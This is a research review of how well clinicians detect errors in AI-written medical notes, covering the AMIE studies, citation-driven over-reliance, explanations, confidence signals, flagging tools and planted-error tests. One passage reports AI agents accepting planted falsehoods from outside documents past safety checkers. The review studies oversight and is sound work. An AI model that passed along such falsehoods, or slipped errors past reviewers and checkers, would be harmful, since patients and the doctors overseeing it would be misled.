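A false entry in the record is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because the AI's note would agree with the record, as happens when signed errors spread between notes. Neither AMIE study tested this, because AMIE had no access to patients' records in the clinic study and worked only from the conversation in the simulation.

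### How Google's guardrailed AMIE works

Vedadi and colleagues call their version of AMIE "guardrailed" because it is not allowed to give patients individual advice. In the interview, AMIE first collects the patient's history. It then lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to choose between them. Finally, it summarises what the patient has told it and asks for corrections or additions. A separate AI component checks each reply for medical advice before it goes out and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times.

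The final summary gives the patient a chance to catch distortion before any doctor sees the case. In one published example, an actor playing a woman with burning stomach pain read AMIE's account of her symptoms and caught an omission, writing back, "you haven't asked about this". The woman had vomited something that looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding. If the actor had agreed with the summary, the reviewing doctor would have had no way of knowing about the vomiting.

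AMIE then writes the note in stages. It starts with what the patient reported and any measurements, such as a temperature taken at home. It writes the diagnosis and plan from that text and the transcript, then writes a message to the patient from the transcript and the whole note. The later stages can draw on the original conversation, but their input also includes any errors from earlier stages.

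In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, a typical symptom of an inflamed gallbladder, and then explained why that diagnosis was less likely. Without that symptom, the argument in the note looks sound.

The last step is the doctor's review, on a screen that shows the transcript beside the note and message. All ten outpatient physicians who helped design it wanted easy access to the transcript.

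The researchers tested the process with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. They ran each scenario three times, once with AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to avoid giving advice. Twenty primary care doctors with more experience reviewed the results without knowing who had done each interview. The researchers told these reviewers to act as if they were responsible for the patient.

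### What the reviewing doctors changed

The reviewers sent AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, often after editing it. In half of the cases, they saw a clinically significant reason to edit AMIE's plan. They commonly added tests or advice to seek more urgent care, and they shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis.

Other physicians then compared the notes before and after editing. They found that the edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. Edits helped more often when a person had done the interview, improving 20% of the early-career doctors' diagnoses and 16.7% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The evaluators judged that the reviewers had not edited AMIE's message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

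These results don't prove that the reviewers lacked skill. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in about 82% of cases, so reviewers had fewer errors to correct and more correct answers they could make worse. They had no training in the task, and they sometimes edited for purposes, such as billing, that the evaluators may not have considered. Some edits helped, particularly those to follow-up arrangements. But overall, the edits didn't improve the diagnoses or the plans by a statistically significant amount, so the study gives hospitals little reason to assume that a doctor's review improves a good AI consultation.

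Most encouragingly, Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented or misremembered. However, they base this on a qualitative reading of the edits and give no count of how many such details the reviewers saw or missed.

Reviewing a case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a complete text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study, though the exact saving is uncertain because the figures come from separate studies. AMIE's cases took slightly longer to review than the human interviewers' cases, probably because its notes were longer. Reviewers interviewed afterwards described the editing as mentally demanding. A clinic that expected each review to take a few seconds would be using a different process from the one in this study.

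### One hundred patients, with a doctor watching

In the clinic study, a physician supervised each conversation live through a shared screen. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients at a Boston primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

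They stopped none of the 100 chats, but with a sample of this size, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

On three occasions, a supervisor spoke to the patient to clarify or correct something. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that the patient's completed surgery was still to come.

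The three remarks are more relevant to gradual distortion than the absence of stops is. A supervisor would not normally stop a chat because "tightness" had become "breathlessness", but was supposed to correct errors with the patient afterwards. The low number of remarks could mean that AMIE made few errors or that supervisors noticed few of them. The study planted no errors that could have shown which was true.

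The study also left out some of the riskiest conversations by excluding patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or needed emergency care. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to challenge AMIE with claims they had read online. Halfway through, the researchers switched AMIE to a smaller, faster model because the original had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the main results combine the two models, so they would not reveal a modest decline.

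The clinicians who later saw these patients returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they said they'd had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. In 75% of the other 44, they found the material helpful, and in 57% they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. They described their visits as more about checking information than gathering it. These visits are a stronger safeguard than reviewing a note because the clinician can question the patient. But clinicians who start from AMIE's account may anchor on it, as some of the supervisors warned.

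Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both studies.

### What a reviewer can't see in the summary

A doctor with little time will probably read the summary first and may not open the transcript. The summary is enough to catch an unsafe plan or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the listed symptoms, but not a change in how the symptoms were recorded, because the AI system based both the symptom list and the diagnosis on the same interpretation of the case. In the gallbladder example, leaving out the pain made the wrong conclusion look more reasonable.

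A doctor who compared the transcript closely with the note would find that omission. The patient's first description of the problem is especially useful because later replies can't change it. As in the calculation of small steps, a doctor who compares the final summary with that description is more likely to notice a shift than one who compares each reply with the one before. Vedadi and colleagues do not report how much of each transcript the reviewers read.

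A reviewer who reads the transcript carefully still can't learn the answer to a question that AMIE never asked. Each of the 60 scenarios came with a list of ten warning signs to ask about. AMIE covered 64.2% of these signs, more than either group of human interviewers. The lists were deliberately longer than a good clinician would need, so the gaps were not necessarily dangerous. But if a note doesn't mention weight loss because nobody asked about it, a reviewer may assume that the patient hasn't lost weight.

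The reviewers in the simulation had few ways to fill such gaps. They could request a follow-up consultation, but they couldn't call the patient or order a test. In interviews, they asked for options like these. They sent 56 of AMIE's 60 messages, and might have sent fewer if they'd had those options.

Neither study tested whether a doctor would notice an account that moved away from the patient's words over many turns. Researchers could test this with the same scenarios by altering AMIE's running summary in small, known steps during some of the chats. They could then compare doctors who saw only the note, doctors who also had the transcript, and doctors who could question the patient. Both studies covered a single conversation per patient, so neither measured distortion that carries over from one AI consultation to the next.

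## Which interface designs help clinicians find errors?

Linking each phrase of an AI summary to its source made readers much better at finding errors in one experiment, but most of those readers were patients. Designs tested on clinicians have had mixed results. Physicians often abandoned correct answers when citations seemed to support the AI's wrong ones, and clinicians left more patients untreated when an AI system withheld doubtful advice. None of these studies tested gradual distortion, so any claim about which designs would help clinicians detect it is an inference.

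### Two measures of reliance

If an AI system is usually right, any design that makes clinicians trust it more will raise their accuracy, even if they stop catching its mistakes. Researchers can separate these effects by recording each clinician's answer before and after they see the AI's.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026) reports an experiment with CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions from guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

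Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and overturned 23 right ones. Two groups of decisions show how well they judged CORA's advice:

| Measure | Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Good outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up of correct advice | Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 switched to CORA's answer | 64.3% |
| Resistance to wrong advice | Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 kept their own answer | 64.6% |

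An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both measures. The physicians overturned 23 right answers but failed to resist wrong advice only 17 times. This implies that CORA was also right in the other six cases, so wrong advice doesn't explain them.

Accuracy is a poor test of an interface. By the same counts, someone who copied every one of CORA's answers would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more often than the physicians were with its help. That person's take-up would be 100% and their resistance zero.

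### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Citations helped physicians accept good advice. When they thought at least one passage supported CORA's right answer, they accepted it in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%), compared with 17 of 50 (34.0%) when they thought none did. But when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, they resisted it in 8 of 23 cases (34.8%), compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when none did.

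These counts are small. The 95% confidence intervals for resistance are 17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

It's also unclear how much of the gap the citations caused, because the researchers didn't randomly assign supportive passages. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to rate the passages as supportive. They may also have been less sure of their own answers on those questions. A group that saw CORA's answers without citations would have helped to settle this, but the experiment didn't include one.

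Physicians had good reason to trust answers that appeared to be supported. By majority vote of the physicians who rated each question, CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where at least one passage supported its answer and 65.8% of the others. When physicians followed supported answers, they corrected 93 mistakes and abandoned 15 right answers. But a passage can concern the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Someone who wanted doctors to accept a false recommendation could therefore cite a genuine guideline on the same subject.

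The researchers suggest testing software that requires an explicit check before a physician revises an answer. Their own experiment came close to this, since physicians had to rate every passage before they could change anything. The physicians still gave up 15 of the 23 right answers when a passage seemed to support the wrong one, so a required check may not be enough.

### Explanations

In theory, an explanation could help clinicians spot a bad answer by showing them the bad reason behind it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. The AI was an image-reading model of its time, not a language model. For some cases, the researchers used deliberately biased versions, such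 as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI and 75.9% with the ordinary model. The biased models cut their accuracy to 61.7%, and adding heatmaps of what the AI had relied on raised it only to 63.9%. The confidence interval for the heatmaps' benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 percentage points, so they may have had no effect, or they may have recovered more than half of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost compared with working without AI.

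The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians could use this clue only if they understood the heatmap and realised that low bone density is not evidence of pneumonia. AuntMinnieEurope reports that about two thirds of the participants didn't know AI could be biased by patients' characteristics, so clinicians with better training might have made better use of the same heatmaps. Heatmaps did seem to help in Pesapane's mammography experiment, where radiologists followed wrong suggestions about half as often with them.

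Written explanations can be more misleading than heatmaps. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested both on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 each with a heatmap, a written explanation, both and neither. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray and was right 70% of the time. Participants then decided whether the finding was present. They gave no answer before seeing the suggestion, so the study can't provide take-up and resistance rates, but their accuracy on wrong suggestions serves a similar purpose.

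When the suggestion was wrong, participants' accuracy was 6.2 points lower with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points lower than with both together. They were most likely to accept a wrong suggestion when the explanation was mostly correct, about 10 points more likely than when they saw no explanation. For example, a text might correctly describe a hazy area at the base of the right lung and then wrongly call it pneumonia. A reader who checks the description finds that it matches the image, which makes the diagnosis seem right too.

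Participants liked written explanations best. They also thought the AI was 17% less accurate with heatmaps than with written explanations, although the same model made the suggestions in both cases. Hospitals therefore shouldn't choose an explanation format by asking clinicians which one they find most helpful.

Explanations also slowed participants down, from an average of 36.0 seconds per X-ray without one to 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. When the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, the combination of heatmap and text worked best, beating no explanation by 6.3 points. But a hospital can't ensure that every wrong suggestion comes with a visibly poor explanation.

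Other research is similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five showed an improvement, six showed no effect and two showed harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

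An explanation can also be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). A doctor who finds nothing wrong with the stated reasons may therefore have checked reasons that played no part in the answer.

### Confidence signals

Some systems withhold advice that is likely to be wrong and tell the clinician to decide alone. Developers often assume that clinicians will then perform as well as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of breathing failure, each with its own treatment. When the AI withheld a prediction, clinicians saw a message saying that the model "defers to you".

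The table shows clinicians' decisions about conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or the system withheld it. It gives missed treatments as a share of the treatments patients needed, and unneeded treatments as a share of those they did not need.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
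| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood what the message meant. Taib's mammogram readers similarly seemed to take an unmarked image as reassurance.

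Experience with AI may help clinicians find errors. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, and by 13 points among those who had not. But the researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group included more physicians and older clinicians.

A real system would probably perform worse than the one in this experiment. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites research in which medical language models often gave an answer even when they had the option to abstain.

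Clinicians may benefit more from a warning that leaves the advice visible, like the accuracy cues that raised physicians' scores in the follow-up to Qazi's trial. A warning also suits AI-drafted notes better, because reviewers are unlikely to notice when doubtful content is left out.

### Highlighting unsupported and missing text

Software can also flag individual sentences in a draft. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that puts a red flag on a sentence in a medical summary if the source doesn't seem to support it. It puts a blue flag on an important sentence in the source if the summary seems to have left it out. A second AI model scores the sentences, and the system flags those that cross a threshold.

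The hospital chooses how often it will tolerate a miss, and the software sets the threshold using documents with known errors. For unsupported sentences, it chooses the threshold with the fewest flags that satisfies

(*n* × *R* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *n* is the number of test documents, *R* is the share of them with at least one unsupported sentence left unflagged, and α is the tolerated risk. With 350 documents and a tolerated risk of 15%, the threshold may leave such a sentence in at most 51 of them.

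The flags covered 73 of the 83 unsupported sentences (88%) that clinicians had identified in 46 documents. To test whether the flags helped reviewers, three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, completed 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without.

Bedi and colleagues' main result is that coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but this includes every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which was not statistically significant. One clinician improved from 20% to 33%, and another from 70% to 71%.

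The red flags had no clear effect on corrections. Clinicians changed or removed 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones. In an automated check of the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinicians had seen flags.

Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without, so the flags did not measurably lengthen them. However, only 17.7% of the roughly 25 omission flags in each review matched a true omission, so about 20 appeared to be false alarms. The list of true omissions came from GPT-5, though, and only 15.2% of the clinicians' own marks matched it. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore be disagreements about what belongs in a summary.

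At a tolerated risk of 15%, the system flagged 26% to 29% of the source sentences for radiology reports and consultations, but 62% to 72% for longer documents. For one set of discharge summaries, it flagged an average of 236 sentences per patient, so a doctor who read them all would be rereading most of the record.

Unsupported text isn't always wrong. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts compared patient summaries with one section of the hospital record. They found 286 unsupported passages in 100 summaries by doctors and 114 in 100 by AI. The doctors had probably drawn on information outside that section, so an interface that flagged unsupported text would have marked many true statements.

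Checking summaries by hand is slow, and experts don't always agree on what is unsupported. Labelling the 100 AI summaries took 20 hours, or about 12 minutes each, and the experts agreed on only 0.67 of the 1.14 unsupported passages in an average summary. *Reverse Probing* (2026) uses these labels to develop a method for marking individual doubtful words. Unsupported passages made up only about 2% of the AI summaries' text, so accurate marking could leave clinicians with much less to reread.

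### Links to the record or the recording

Links from statements in an AI summary to passages in the source let the reader check a statement without searching the whole source. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes an interface that highlights the matching passage of a medical note when the reader hovers over a phrase in the summary. A false statement may have no link, or may link to a passage that contradicts it. In one example, a summary mentioned extra tests to monitor blood pressure, but the linked passage called the patient's hypertension stable.

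The researchers analysed results from 20 people, mostly members of a hospital's patient and family council. When a summary contained an error, participants answered 28 of 40 questions correctly with links and 5 of 40 without. They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9.

This large effect may not carry over to clinicians. A doctor would probably have found more of the errors without links, leaving less room for improvement. The questions also directed readers to the part of the summary that contained the error, whereas a doctor reviewing a note doesn't know which sentence to check. Experts judged only 129 of the 159 links completely correct, with 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong.

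Clinicians may not follow the links to source notes that an interface gives them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) gave eight physicians AI summaries of heart failure patients' records, with references to the original notes at the end. The physicians relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions about the patients. Their accuracy was 86.7% with the summary available and 88.1% with only the record, and their speed was also similar. Neither difference was statistically significant.

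Verma and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the physicians found in the summaries. Physicians said they valued the references, but some wanted to see a source by hovering over the text instead of scrolling to the end. Kambhamettu's design works this way, so clinicians might use it more.

Links are less useful for finding omissions, because omitted text has no link to click. To look for omissions, readers using Kambhamettu's interface could hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covered. Any passage left unhighlighted was potentially missing from the summary.

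None of these studies linked a note to a recording of the visit. Such links would let a doctor hear what the patient said instead of relying on memory, but listening is slow. Ten seconds of audio for each of 20 sentences would take over three minutes. *For the record* found that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an entire draft. Doctors would probably have to reserve the audio for doses, follow-up dates and other details where a small mistake matters.

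### Showing changes between versions

A version comparison marks the words that differ between two texts, like tracked changes in a word processor. None of these studies measured whether the comparison helps clinicians find errors, how much reading time it adds or how many harmless changes it marks.

A version comparison would at least draw attention to changes that are easy to miss. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that language models systematically altered how certain a diagnosis sounded, yet their outputs still scored around 82% on an automatic measure of similarity to a reference text under every condition tested. A reviewer might also accept the new wording because it reads well, but the comparison would mark the change from "possible" to "definite".

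AI systems often reword whole sentences without changing their meaning, so a comparison could mark half the page, and clinicians would probably learn to ignore the marks. Software could mark less text by comparing only the facts that should not change without a recorded reason.

### Which designs could expose gradual distortion?

For gradual distortion, the choice of source matters more than the choice of interface design. In the invented nodule example, the radiologist recommended a scan in three months, the second-to-last note gave "6 to 12 months", and the last note gave 12 months. The table shows what a doctor would probably see when reviewing the last note.

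| Design | If the software uses the previous note | If the software uses the first radiology report |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on unsupported text | No flag, because the source allows 12 months | A flag on the interval |
| Link to the source | A passage that seems to agree | A passage that says three months |
| Version comparison | A small change | A fourfold increase |
| Explanation or citation | A plausible reason for waiting 12 months | Possibly the same reason, unless it quotes the report |
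| Confidence signal | High confidence, because the notes agree | Lower confidence, if the model notices the conflict |

Flags, links and version comparisons could show the whole change if they used the original report. Explanations and confidence signals are less reliable because they depend on the AI system to detect the conflict.

*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) provides evidence that errors in AI-written notes can pass into later summaries. Researchers added simulated AI-written content to older hospital records and had language models summarise them. Tentative diagnoses that the record didn't support passed into the summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. A link from such a summary would lead to a note that did contain the diagnosis. The study did not simulate several rounds of copying, so it doesn't show whether such errors grow over time.

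An interface that shows individual details clearly may still not reveal an error in the overall conclusion. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of AI for judging how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let readers check individual lesions but not the logic behind the stage the AI assigned. Similarly, a doctor could confirm every sentence of a note and still not notice that years of small omissions had made a worsening illness look stable.

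None of these designs would reveal a shift in an AI system's advice across patients, because the doctor still sees one case at a time. The error guarantee for CARE's flags also holds only while new documents resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If an update gradually changed the drafts, the flags could start to miss more errors without any sign on the screen.

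## Which changes to the review process help?

Automated proofreading probably has the best direct evidence for helping clinicians catch errors, because it found real errors in real radiology reports. Asking clinicians to form their own view before they see the AI's has protected them only partly. Neither change would reveal advice that shifts slowly across hundreds of patients. A simple statistical chart of the AI's drafts could reveal such a shift and take almost none of clinicians' time, but nobody appears to have published results from using one this way.

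### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors who consulted an AI before answering with doctors who consulted it afterwards. In the trial, 70 US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases. They then gave the AI both the case and their answers, and could revise those answers.

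Doctors who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85%. Those who answered first averaged 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. The 3-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most directly.

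These results don't show that seeing the AI first is safer. The AI scored higher than the unaided doctors and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so following it more closely would tend to raise doctors' scores. An order that kept doctors more independent could produce lower scores in this trial and still protect patients from a faulty system. To test this, researchers would have to plant errors in the advice and compare the two orders again.

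Doctors who answered first still sometimes did worse after consulting the AI. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

Experiments with wrong advice test this more directly, and they suggest that making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer gives limited protection. The physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* answered first but still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. Giving a rating first also made little difference to the radiologists in Pesapane's study.

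Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more common. The experts had probably forgotten their first estimates after two weeks, so the study is weaker evidence about the effect of committing to an answer just before seeing the AI's.

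When the answer is a number, a hospital can calculate how far the AI pulled it:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer).

A weight of zero means the clinician ignored the AI, and a weight of one means they adopted its figure. If a radiologist measures a nodule at 9 mm, sees 6 mm in the AI's draft and settles on 7 mm, the weight is (7 − 9) ÷ (6 − 9), or 0.67. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk in which the average was 0.54. A weight near 0.5 can be sensible, because the average of two good independent estimates is usually better than either. The danger is that a clinician may give wrong advice as much weight as right advice. A hospital can check for this only if clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's, which may be one of the better reasons to ask them to.

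Some evidence favours having clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own assessment. So judging first probably reduces the AI's influence but does not eliminate it.

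The order also affects the AI. In a sample of 58 cases from Everett's trial, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. Lopez and colleagues found the same echo. It seems easy to fix, since the software could analyse the case before the doctor types anything and hide the result until the doctor has answered.

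Doctors take longer when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. In Everett's study, they averaged 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds when the AI did. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

### Writing the note first

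For AI drafts, the added work is greater, because a clinician who writes a full note before opening the draft has already done the work the draft was meant to save. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (2026) describes a Yale study that used this order. First-year medical students interviewed an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. Then 47 of them received an ambient AI scribe's note of the same interview and wrote a combined version.

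Trained raters, who didn't know which version they were reading, gave the two versions similar scores on nine of ten elements. On the tenth, the patient's main complaint, the share of fully acceptable entries fell from 45% to 34%. The scribe had included how long the symptoms had lasted in only eight of its 47 entries for that element, so some students may have shortened a complete entry to match an incomplete one. If so, writing their own notes first didn't stop those students from adopting the scribe's omission.

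That finding may be due to chance. Its P value was 0.05, and if the ten comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest first scores improved, but that isn't good evidence of a benefit, because unusually low scores tend to rise on a second scoring anyway. The study also had no group that started from the scribe's note, so it can't show whether writing first protected anyone.

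In a quicker version, which nobody appears to have tested, the clinician would write down only a few facts before opening the draft, such as the diagnosis, any new doses and the follow-up date. They would then check the draft against this list for omissions.

The same reasoning applies to older reports. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, a review of veterinary imaging, passes on advice that radiologists should read previous reports only after interpreting the new images. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. A radiologist measured the same liver tumours on nine scans in date order and concluded that the disease was stable, but comparing the second visit directly with the eighth clearly showed that it had progressed. This single case did not involve AI, but it closely resembles gradual distortion, and comparison with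 a fixed baseline revealed the error.

### Automated proofreading

Shen, Wu and colleagues, in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, ran DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, on 800 real emergency reports awaiting final review. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists judged that 117 of these contained true errors, a positive predictive value (the share of flags that were right) of 56.5%. The most common true errors were omissions (56 cases), typically a finding that the report described but left out of its conclusion. Of the 90 false alarms, 17 still suggested a useful improvement.

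The burden on radiologists looks modest. They would have to recheck about one report in four and would find a true error in more than half of those. But Shen and colleagues didn't count the errors the model missed in the 800 reports, so its sensitivity in real use is unknown.

On a test set of 100 reports with 64 planted errors, the model found 84% of the errors when its instructions included six example reports and 61% when they didn't. In the same part of the experiment, residents found 52% to 53%, attending radiologists 69% to 70% and senior radiologists 84% to 94%. In this test, 91.5% of the model's flags were right, compared with 56.5% on real reports. The fall is partly expected because errors are rarer in real reports, but a hospital that relied on the test set would have expected far fewer false alarms.

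A proofreader of this kind checks whether a report is internally consistent, without using the image. It can flag a report with "left" in the findings and "right" in the conclusion, but it will miss errors in a text that is consistently wrong, like the last note in the nodule example.

### Checks before text enters the record

Software can also check an AI system's text before saving it. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* on six AI agents, including current models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents completed radiology paperwork for 48 invented cases, with tasks such as recording who knew about an urgent finding or updating the status of a follow-up scan. For 43 of the cases, the researchers also made a version in which one outside document contained a plausible falsehood. For example, one transfer letter put a collapsed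 lung on the wrong side.

With only basic permissions in place, 19.4% of attempts produced a serious error. Adding eleven fixed rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current, lowered this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Also adding an AI checker, which read the sources and looked for contradictions, wrong dates and statements more certain than the evidence supported, lowered the rate to 13.2%, about a third below the rate with basic permissions alone.

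Only 191 of the 595 actions that the combined system blocked (32%) would have caused an error. The agents handled the false alarms by revising their work, so clinicians spent no time on them, but they would if a hospital sent each one to a person. The researchers also tried a larger, more capable checker with two of the agents, and it did not reduce errors further.

Even with both safeguards, 17.4% of the attempts with a misleading document ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened the document and accepted its false information, and more than half of their false written statements cited it. The checker read the same documents, so it often had no more reason than the agents to doubt them.

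### Why a second check must fail on different cases

Suppose a clinician and a checker each miss 30 out of 100 faulty drafts. If their misses are independent, the checker will miss 30% of the clinician's 30, so both will miss nine. If they miss exactly the same drafts, the checker adds nothing. If they never miss the same draft, they will catch all 100 between them. The checker's miss rate is 30% in every case, so a hospital can't tell from that figure how much the checker will help.

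*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap before they adopt an AI system. Clinicians would judge a set of cases without AI, the system would judge the same cases, and reviewers would score both against a reference answer. In the paper's hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, the clinician gets 95 wrong and the system gets 75 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000), so 15 is roughly twice as many as chance would produce.

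The model in this example would still be a useful check, because it is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong. But because their errors overlap, at least 15 errors would remain instead of seven, even if the clinician always recognised when the model was right.

Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a system if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This rule would be very hard to apply. They calculate that a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time in an audit of 1,000 cases, and 60% with 20,000. To pass an audit of 1,000 cases, the pair could share at most two errors, when chance alone would produce seven. Most hospitals would learn more from reading the shared errors one by one to see what they have in common.

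Errors coincide partly because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which the cancers that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI, and a software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A checker can also copy the person it is checking, as the AI did in Everett's trial.

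The clinician and the checker may miss the same gradual distortion because both rely on the last signed note. A weaker model that reads the first report could therefore be a better check.

A second clinician can also fail in the same way as the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* explains that the two readers in breast screening typically work independently, and an arbitration step settles any disagreement. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* found that an AI system could replace one of two human readers of eye photographs with comparable accuracy in selected settings, substantially reducing the amount of human reading. In both arrangements, each reader judges the image. But a second doctor who reviews an AI draft after a colleague has corrected it starts from approved text, and so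 might miss the same errors as the colleague, at twice the cost.

### Planted test cases

Airports use a method called threat image projection to test security screeners as they work. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who report the threat see a message that it was a test, and those who let the bag through see a message that they missed it.

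This system most clearly helps airports measure screeners' performance, because they can count missed test images but not missed real weapons. Screeners also see threats more often, including test images, and get immediate feedback. It is harder to establish whether the tests improve detection of real threats, because these are so rare.

Nobody appears to have published a study that planted errors in the AI drafts clinicians handle at work. The physicians in Biro's study knew they were in a simulation. Evans and colleagues did something similar with images, inserting old mammograms into radiologists' normal workload.

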